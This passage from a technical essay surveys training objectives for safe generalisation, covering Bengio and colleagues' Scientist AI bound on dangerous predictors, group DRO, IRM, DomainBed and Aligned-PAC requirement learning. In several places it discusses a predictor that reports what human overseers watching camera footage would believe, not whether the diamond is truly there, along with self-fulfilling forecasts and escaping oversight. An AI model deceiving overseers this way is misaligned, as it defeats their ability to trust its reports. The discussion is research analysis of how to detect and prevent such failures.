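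In the vault example, the predictor could answer separate queries about what a person watching the footage would say and whether the diamond is still there. The wording of the query then separates the human simulator from the direct translator. Bengio and colleagues claim only a partial solution, since a network could still hold information that it never expresses in words.

Unlike empirical risk, the training objective J must be zero if the predictor matches the posterior on every query in a fixed family, and positive otherwise. A weighted average of KL divergences from the posterior would meet this requirement, although nobody can calculate the posterior exactly at this scale. Only one set of answers to these queries minimises J, because each query has exactly one correct answer, even if it concerns a situation absent from the data. For example, the correct answer to a query about smoke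 without heat might be ½.

### Ignoring the consequences of predictions

A forecast that a bank is likely to fail can cause the failure by leading depositors to withdraw their money. If developers selected predictors by their accuracy after release, they would favour those whose forecasts caused the events they predicted. Bengio and colleagues therefore forbid any training signal that rewards, ranks or selects a predictor for the effects of releasing its answers. Each training run uses a fixed dataset, and anything that happens after release can enter only the dataset for a later run. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

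A perfect posterior does not always determine which forecast to publish. Suppose a bank will fail with probability 5% if the published probability of failure is below 50%, and with probability 90% otherwise. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would then both be accurate if published. The posterior gives the chance of failure after each possible announcement, but the choice between them has to be made separately. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the program around the predictor, which has to follow explicit, audited criteria. It might prefer the forecast with the lower risk of harm.

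They also give a mathematical version of the rule, based on symmetry. If swapping some possible futures leaves the prior unchanged, it must also leave training unchanged. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and the published prediction influences which way it goes. If a predictor with the required symmetry pushed the point right at −3, it would have to push it left equally hard at 3. Such a predictor could steer the point towards 0 from both sides, but not towards 5.

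How much protection this gives depends on how many symmetries the real world has. Left and right are mirror images on a line, but escaping human oversight has no obvious mirror image. Bengio and colleagues call this dependence a critical caveat but do not analyse it.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

If training reached the posterior exactly, the system would be safe as long as the posterior's predictions were safe. Real training doesn't reach it exactly, so Bengio and colleagues also bound the probability of getting a dangerous predictor at any point during training.

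The designer describes a harmful event H. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of H, compared with giving no answer. Log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a rise in probability from 0.1% to 0.2% is an increase of about 0.69. If the estimated increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer. A predictor is dangerous if, under the posterior, deploying it behind this guardrail would still raise the log-odds of H by more than the designer allows.

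Now sort all possible predictors into narrow bands by their value of J. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among networks with random initial weights, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. Then

Pr(training gives a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

The overall probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R because it is an average over bands, and in every band the share of dangerous predictors after training is at most C × R. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing.

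The case for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues describe a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 turns of conversation with each of 100 users for serious harm to occur. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the 10,000 mistakes were independent, the share making all of them would be 10^(−20,000). They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

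Their appendix gives a more careful, geometric version. Suppose the predictors in a band deviate from the posterior in directions spread evenly over a million-dimensional space, and a predictor is dangerous only if at least 1% of its squared deviation lies in 100 particular dimensions. On average, those dimensions contain 0.01% of the squared deviation, and the probability that they contain at least 1% is below 10^(−7,800).

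A real network's answers are far from independent, because they all come from the same weights. If one random network in a million had a fault that lowered all its estimates of harm together, R would be at least one in a million, however many separate mistakes the harm required. Answers on different subjects can change together, as they did when fine-tuning on 208 archaic bird names changed a model's answers about inventions and US states. The comparison is only suggestive, because that model relied on associations from earlier training on human text, and Scientist AI would not start from a pretrained language model. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the deviations that cause harm barely affect J.

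They argue that C is small because training contains no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so any concentration on them would have to be accidental. This removes the most obvious cause of a large C but does not quantify the others. In the earlier experiments on handwritten digits, typical random networks that fitted 600 images made about twice as many errors on new images as trained networks did, so training changes which predictors are common at a given level of fit. A factor of two would hardly matter here, but we can infer little from small image networks about the factor for coordinated errors in a large system.

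Like the counting argument for scheming, the bound depends on a measure, but it specifies the measure, which is the distribution of initial weights, and includes a factor for how far training departs from it. The bound is also partly testable, because researchers could search for dangerous predictors within a band. Finding many would refute a claim that R is small, though finding none would not confirm it.

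### What the designer still has to supply

Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for contextualisation but give no finished algorithm for it. Whoever builds one will have to decide what counts as a direct measurement and supply the prior. Bengio and colleagues suggest a prior that covers a very wide range of causal models and favours those with short descriptions. As in the fire alarm example, though, which models have short descriptions depends on how one describes them.

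Contextualisation would help with misleading labels like those in the health-care case. It would record that an insurer paid $8,000 for a patient's care, without treating this as the amount of care the patient needed. Whether the posterior then estimates that need correctly depends on other records, such as the blood tests in Obermeyer and colleagues' study. Without them, lower need and poorer access to care could explain the lower spending equally well, and which explanation came out as more probable would depend on the prior.

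The accuracy argument also requires the prior to cover at least one correct model of the world. Bengio and colleagues defend this assumption by allowing models in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should cover every known scientific theory. This makes misspecification less likely in principle than with the Poisson distributions. But a correct model of the whole world might be very long. A prior that favours short descriptions would then give it a tiny weight, and shorter, wrong models could dominate until a vast amount of data had ruled them out. The bound ln(1/w) still holds, but it is weak when the weight w is that small.

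Bengio and colleagues define danger by comparing a predictor with the posterior rather than with the true probabilities. If the posterior gives a disaster a 0.1% chance when the true chance is 20%, a predictor that repeats the 0.1% counts as honest, and nothing in the theorem counts against deploying it. They acknowledge that whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards is a separate question. They also exclude misuse, harm from honest mistakes, and the safety of agents built around the predictor.

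Even unlimited data would not settle every question of fact. Suppose that in one model of the world the diamond is in its vault, that in another a thief has taken it and replaced the footage without leaving a trace, and that both models give every possible record the same probability. No amount of data can then move the odds between them away from the prior odds. The guardrail offers some protection, because a 10% probability of theft would raise its estimate of harm and could lead it to withhold an answer. Giving hidden thieves more weight in the prior makes the system more cautious, but also makes it decline to answer more often when nothing is wrong.

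## Training against several distributions or requirements

Scientist AI would replace ERM's objective with a posterior. Less radical methods keep a loss on labelled examples but split the data into several distributions and set requirements for each.

Designers split the data because a single average can hide a serious failure. Suppose 95% of a hospital's patients belong to one group and 5% to another, and the designer has two models with the error rates below, in per cent.

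| Model | Large group | Small group | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 60 | 3.95 | 60 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

ERM picks A, and a designer who minimises the error in the worst group picks B. Per 10,000 patients, B makes 380 more errors in the large group and 275 fewer in the small one. The data cannot show whether that exchange is worth making.

### Worst-group training

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with a maximum. If R_g(f) is the risk of f within group g, it looks for the f that minimises

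max over groups g of R_g(f)

The risk on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group risks, so it never exceeds the largest of them. So if the largest group risk is low, the predictor does well no matter how the group proportions change after training.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network trained by ERM correctly classified 97.3% of test pictures overall but only 60.0% in its worst group.

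Switching to the worst-group objective did not reliably help. Worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds, but it stayed at 41.1% on a collection of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and very few of the blond people were men. The networks could fit every training example, and a predictor with no training loss in any group minimises both the average loss and the worst-group loss. Training could therefore return the same predictor under either objective.

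The objective made a large difference once the researchers prevented a perfect fit, either by penalising large weights or by stopping training early. The table gives each method's worst-group accuracy, in per cent, after tuning. In the middle column, every group has equal weight in the average. The sentence pairs come from MNLI, and their groups depend on whether a sentence contains a word such as "never", which usually goes with contradiction.

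| Dataset | ERM | Equal weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Celebrity faces | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Group DRO cost between 1.4 and 3.5 percentage points of average accuracy.

Reweighting is simpler and sometimes enough. In the hospital example, ERM switches to B as soon as the small group's weight exceeds 6.8%. But suitable weights may not exist. Suppose there are two groups, and three models have error rates of 0% and 10%, 10% and 0%, and 6% and 6% on them. The third model has the lowest worst-group error, but for any weights, one of the other two has a weighted average error of 5% or less, so ERM never picks the third. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist if the loss is convex in the model's parameters, which is not true of neural networks.

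The designer has to name the groups and have examples from each. The fire alarm data contain no examples of smoke without heat, and all four alarms have zero loss on both groups that do occur.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Group DRO trains a model for new mixtures of familiar groups. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) wanted predictors that remain accurate under larger changes. They imagine a network that learns to tell cows from camels by the colour of the landscape. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies between the two environments, while the link between cows and their shape presumably does not, so a learner that keeps the environments separate has evidence about which link to rely on.

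Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) treats a predictor as a set of features Φ(x) followed by a final rule w. It minimises

Σ R_e(w∘Φ), summed over training environments e,

subject to w being the best possible rule on top of Φ in every environment separately.

A numerical example from the same paper has a label y with one cause and one effect. The cause x₁ is random with variance σ², y is x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and the effect x₂ is y plus noise of variance 1. The variance σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The best linear prediction from both features is

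(x₁ + σ²x₂) / (σ² + 1)

Least squares fitted to both features puts a weight of 0.91 on x₂ in the first environment and 0.95 in the second, and its mean squared error is below 1 in both. The rule y = x₁ has much larger errors, 10 and 20, but its weight of 1 is the best weight in both environments when x₁ is the only feature. ERM relies mainly on x₂, so if somebody later sets x₂ to a million, its predictions will be off by more than 900,000, while the rule y = x₁ will still work. Group DRO has the same weakness here, because using x₂ lowers the error in each training environment. This is a structural failure in D'Amour and colleagues' sense, since the most accurate predictor on the training data has to use the unreliable feature.

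IRM's constraint is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, replaces it with a penalty. IRMv1 multiplies a predictor's outputs by a number w and measures the slope of the loss at w = 1 in each environment. If the slope is not zero, rescaling the outputs would reduce the loss in that environment, so the final rule is not optimal there. IRMv1 adds the squared slopes, times a constant λ, to the total risk. In the example, y = x₁ and the rule that always returns 0 are the only linear predictors with zero slope in both environments. The rule that always returns 0 has twice the squared error of y = x₁, so minimising the penalised risk with a large λ gives y = x₁.

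Two environments are enough here because there is only one unstable feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed a classification problem in which the inputs are a linear function of the stable and unstable features. IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than unstable features, and otherwise relies on some of the unstable ones. In the non-linear case, they show that a predictor can nearly minimise IRM's penalised objective and match the intended predictor on the training environments, yet behave like the ERM predictor in an environment that differs enough from them. According to *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, the practical version of IRM can also miss natural invariances on very simple problems and do worse than ERM.

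### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight specialised methods, including IRM and group DRO. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained on all but one of a dataset's domains, tested on the remaining one, and repeated this for every domain, training 45,900 networks in total.

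Every method has settings, such as IRM's λ, and a designer with no data from the new domain can choose them only by accuracy on the training domains. For comparison, the researchers also chose settings using data from the test domain, which such a designer would not have. The table gives average test accuracy in per cent. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which the link between a digit's colour and its label changes between domains.

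| Datasets | Settings chosen on | ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | Training domains | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| All seven | Test domain | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 |
| Colored MNIST | Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Colored MNIST | Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 |

No method beat ERM's overall average by more than one point, however the researchers chose the settings.

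This is strong evidence that the specialised methods of the time offered little in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about the problem IRM was meant for, because in six of the seven datasets the domain changes how the pictures look but probably not which label is right. On Colored MNIST, IRM did far better than ERM once its settings were chosen using the test domain. Choosing them by accuracy on the training domains tends to favour settings that defeat IRM's purpose, because a network that uses colour is more accurate on those domains.

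DomainBed's results don't contradict those for Waterbirds, because DomainBed tested models on domains that were absent from training. In Waterbirds, every group in the test also appeared in training, and the researchers could choose settings by worst-group accuracy.

Data augmentation also gave ERM some help. For the five datasets not based on MNIST, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz randomly altered the colours of training pictures and turned some of them grey. They describe such changes as a way of removing features, so the changes also reflect a designer's belief about what a network should ignore.

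Later comparisons have depended heavily on tuning. *ERM++* (2023) reported that ERM, when tuned more carefully, outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed. On the dataset of photographs, cartoons, sketches and art, *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 86.4% for the newer method SAGM, 83.8% for ERM and 81.1% for IRM. But ERM had reached 85.7% on this dataset in the original DomainBed experiments, so a difference in tuning could account for most of SAGM's lead.

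### Pairs that should get the same answer

More information from the designer can help where a new objective does not. *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026 version) uses pairs of inputs that ought to get the same answer, such as pictures of one bird against two backgrounds. The method computes features for each picture with a pretrained network and subtracts the features of one member of each pair from those of the other. It finds the directions in which these differences are largest, removes those directions from all the features, and then trains a predictor as usual.

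In the fire alarm example, an engineer might declare that the alarm should give the same answer for smoke with or without heat. The two inputs, (1,1) and (0,1), differ only in heat, so the method removes the heat feature and leaves an alarm that copies the smoke sensor. A homeowner who wanted OR would agree with the engineer about that pair but still get the wrong alarm, because the method removes heat for every input, including those without smoke.

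On a version of Colored MNIST with 256 such pairs, the method raised accuracy from ERM's 17.0% to 67.9%. On Waterbirds, with 240 pairs, worst-group accuracy rose from 52.7% to 70.1%. Group DRO, which uses group labels but no pairs, reached 79.8% on the same features, so the group labels helped more than the pairs on this dataset. Adding the pairs to Group DRO raised its accuracy to 81.9%.

The pairs mainly protect against whatever differs within each pair. In UrbanCars, both the background and a nearby object are misleading clues to the type of car. Worst-group accuracy was 56.7% with 256 pairs that varied only the background, 43.8% with 256 that varied only the object, and 71.9% with 128 of each. Plain ERM reached 20.4%.

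### Statistical invariants

Vapnik's predicates, introduced in the first section, narrow the set of admissible functions using data from a single distribution. Each predicate requires a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities to equal the sum of the actual labels under the same weights. Vapnik calls this equality a statistical invariant.

Suppose the hospital's small group has 50 patients in the training data, 20 of them ill, and a model gives each of the 50 a 10% probability of illness, for a total of 5. A predicate that equals 1 for this group and 0 for everybody else requires the probabilities to total 20, so it excludes the model, however accurate the model is on other patients. If the predictions are linear in the weights, each such requirement is a linear equation, and three independent predicates leave seven of ten weights free to adjust. The true probabilities satisfy every invariant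 apart from sampling error, so narrowing the class this way should do little to exclude the best predictor, and the learner has fewer candidates to tell apart.

But any predictor that exactly reproduces the training labels satisfies every possible invariant. Invariants therefore cannot rule out any of the four fire alarms, or a predictor that has memorised the data. They are useful for choosing among predictors that fit the training labels imperfectly, when data are scarce or noisy.

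### Requirements as a sample

Groups, environments, pairs and predicates all represent something the designer thought of. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) ask when a learner that meets its training requirements will also meet requirements it has never seen. Their framework, Aligned-PAC learning, extends the ordinary PAC guarantee from new examples to new requirements.

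The main example is a driving system that learns to imitate people. On a wide road, drivers drift a little to either side, and a model lowers its log loss by predicting that drift slightly better. When the human driver steers round a rare hazard, a model that gives equal probability to hitting it and steering round it has a log loss of only ln 2, or 0.69. If such hazards make up one moment in a million, this adds less than a millionth to the average loss, so a model can improve its average while becoming much more dangerous.

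A requirement t has three parts: a loss, a distribution of examples and a threshold τ. (The paper calls it a proxy.) Write r_t(f) for the expected loss of f under that loss and distribution. The predictor meets the requirement if r_t(f) is at most τ. Requirements come from a distribution T, and the aim is to minimise the probability of violating one:

Pr[ r_t(f) > τ_t ], with t drawn from T

In the hospital example, suppose there are two equally likely requirements, one per group, that the error rate be at most 10%. Model A violates one of them, so its score is ½, while B violates neither and scores 0. Lowering A's error in the large group from 1% to zero would not change its score, because A already meets that requirement.

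The learner receives n requirements drawn from T and can sample examples for each. Earlier work on constrained learning had studied individual requirements of this form. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua emphasise the attempt to generalise from a sample of requirements.

### Estimating the misalignment gap

To measure how well success carries over, the paper uses the average squared violation:

V(f; Q) = E[ max(0, r_t(f) − τ_t)² ], with t drawn from Q

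The misalignment gap is this quantity for the whole family minus the same quantity for the training requirements:

G(f) = V(f; T) − V(f; T_train)

If training had included only the requirement for the large group, model A would have a training violation of zero. Its error rate in the small group exceeds the threshold by 0.5, so V(f; T) is ½ × 0.25 = 0.125, and the gap is also 0.125. A model that violated all requirements equally would have no gap, so a small gap is reassuring only if the training violation is also small.

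Theorem 1 concerns a predictor that is fixed before the evaluation begins, with losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. The evaluator draws N fresh requirements from T, draws N times from the training requirements, and tests the predictor on k new examples for each. To estimate the gap to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to take

N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε² and k = 1/ε

both rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 3,506 and k is 10. With two sets of N requirements, that makes 70,120 examples. The theorem needs no limit on the complexity of the model class, since the predictor cannot have adapted to the evaluation. Developers who change the system in response to the result need fresh requirements to evaluate it again, or an analysis that allows for the selection.

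An error of 0.1 is large on this scale. A system that met all its training requirements but exceeded every threshold in the wider family by 0.3 would have a gap of only 0.09, so an estimate of zero would not rule out such a system. Reducing the error to 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

The number of examples grows as 1/ε³ because each requirement needs several. Suppose a system's true error rate on some requirement is exactly at the threshold of 50%. The system does not violate the requirement, but in about 38% of tests with ten examples, it will get more than half of them wrong. The measured squared violation therefore averages 1/80 instead of zero, and testing more requirements of this kind does not remove the bias.

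The paper's multilevel estimator handles this more efficiently. It first assesses many requirements with a single example each, then estimates how the result would change with two examples, four, eight and so on. For the change from four to eight, it draws a requirement and eight examples and splits the examples into halves. If the average losses in the two halves are 0.25 and 0.75 and the threshold is 0.5, the squared violations are 0 and 0.0625, which average 0.031. All eight examples together have an average loss of 0.5 and no violation, so the correction is −0.031. When the halves are large, their average losses are usually close, so the later corrections are small and can be estimated from a few requirements. The sum of the first assessment and the corrections has the same expected value as testing every requirement with the largest number of examples.

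The number of examples the multilevel estimator needs grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method has a better worst-case rate. But with the sample sizes used in the proof, an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence takes about 4 million examples and 1 million fresh requirements, far more than the simple method needs. The multilevel estimator needs fewer examples than the simple method only when the error is below about 0.0015, where both need about 20 billion. Better constants might give it an advantage at practical sample sizes.

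A pass-or-fail test in the same paper looks more practical. The evaluator draws fresh requirements and accepts the system only if its average loss meets the threshold on every one. With 60 requirements and 35 examples for each (2,100 examples in all), a system that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 10% of the family has at most a 5% chance of passing. A good system can fail by chance if its true loss is close to some of the thresholds.

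### Combining models

To meet the training requirements, the paper adapts boosting, which trains a series of models and gives more weight each time to what the earlier ones got wrong.

1. Give all n training requirements equal weight.
2. Train a model to minimise the weighted average of their expected losses.
3. Test the model on a fresh example for each requirement. Raise the weights of requirements where the loss exceeds the threshold, lower the others, and go back to step 2.
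4. After B rounds, keep all B models and pick one at random for each use.

Choosing between models at random can give a lower worst-group expected error than any one of them. Of the earlier models, one has error rates of 0% and 10% on the two groups, and another has 10% and 0%. Tossing a fair coin to choose between these two gives an expected error of 5% in each group, which is lower than the third model's 6%.

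The guarantee rests on two assumptions. First, some single predictor in the model class meets practically every requirement in the family with a margin γ to spare. Requirements from both the homeowner and the archive keeper would break this assumption, because no alarm can both sound and stay silent when there is smoke without heat. Second, step 2 always produces a model whose expected loss is within some ξ < γ of the best available, whatever the weights. This is a stronger condition than low training loss, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua do not claim that stochastic gradient descent always meets it.

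Let ρ = γ − ξ. If both assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ the random combination meets all n training requirements after

B = 32 ln((n + 1)/δ) / ρ²

rounds. For 100 requirements, ρ = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is 24,355 models. Fewer may do in practice, but a developer of large networks could not train anything like that number. The guarantee also covers only the average over the models. A car that picked one of them for each trip could sometimes pick one that handles cyclists badly.

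The theorem also does not extend to unseen requirements. If the class is finite and the learner knows each expected loss exactly, the union bound from the section on ERM applies, with requirements in place of examples. With 1,000 candidate predictors and 10,000 training requirements, there is 95% confidence that every candidate's share of violated requirements in training is within 0.023 of its share in the family. For neural networks, this kind of bound is as uninformative here as it is in ERM. The main question that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open is how many requirements a network must train on before it satisfies new ones.

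### Choosing the family

Every guarantee in the paper is relative to T, but the paper does not specify how to choose T. If T contains a requirement about smoke without heat and another about heat without smoke, it can determine which fire alarm to use. If every requirement in T concerns only the two combinations of smoke and heat that occurred in training, all four alarms meet every requirement, and each has an estimated gap of zero.

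The probabilities in T matter as much as the requirements it contains. A designer can give hazards a large share of T however rare they are on the road, which is an advantage over ordinary risk. But a requirement with a share of only one in 10,000 has about a 70% chance of not appearing in a fresh sample of 3,506, and a complete violation of it adds at most 0.0001 to V. The average over requirements can therefore hide a failure, just as the average over patients did. Conversely, writing many near-copies of one requirement gives it more influence than anybody intended.

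Researchers wrote stress tests like those in the retraining experiments by hand, after suspecting a particular weakness. Thousands of independent requirements would be hard to produce that way, so Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write them from a description of the intended behaviour. A fixed generator defines a distribution over requirements, so the theorems would apply, but their guarantees would cover the kinds of requirements that this generator tends to produce. If the generator and the system under test overlook the same kind of case, drawing more requirements from the generator will not reveal the problem.

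People can have the same blind spot. In the vault example, suppose human judges score every requirement about the diamond and can see only the camera footage. A system that reports what the judges would believe then meets every requirement, no matter how many new ones are added.
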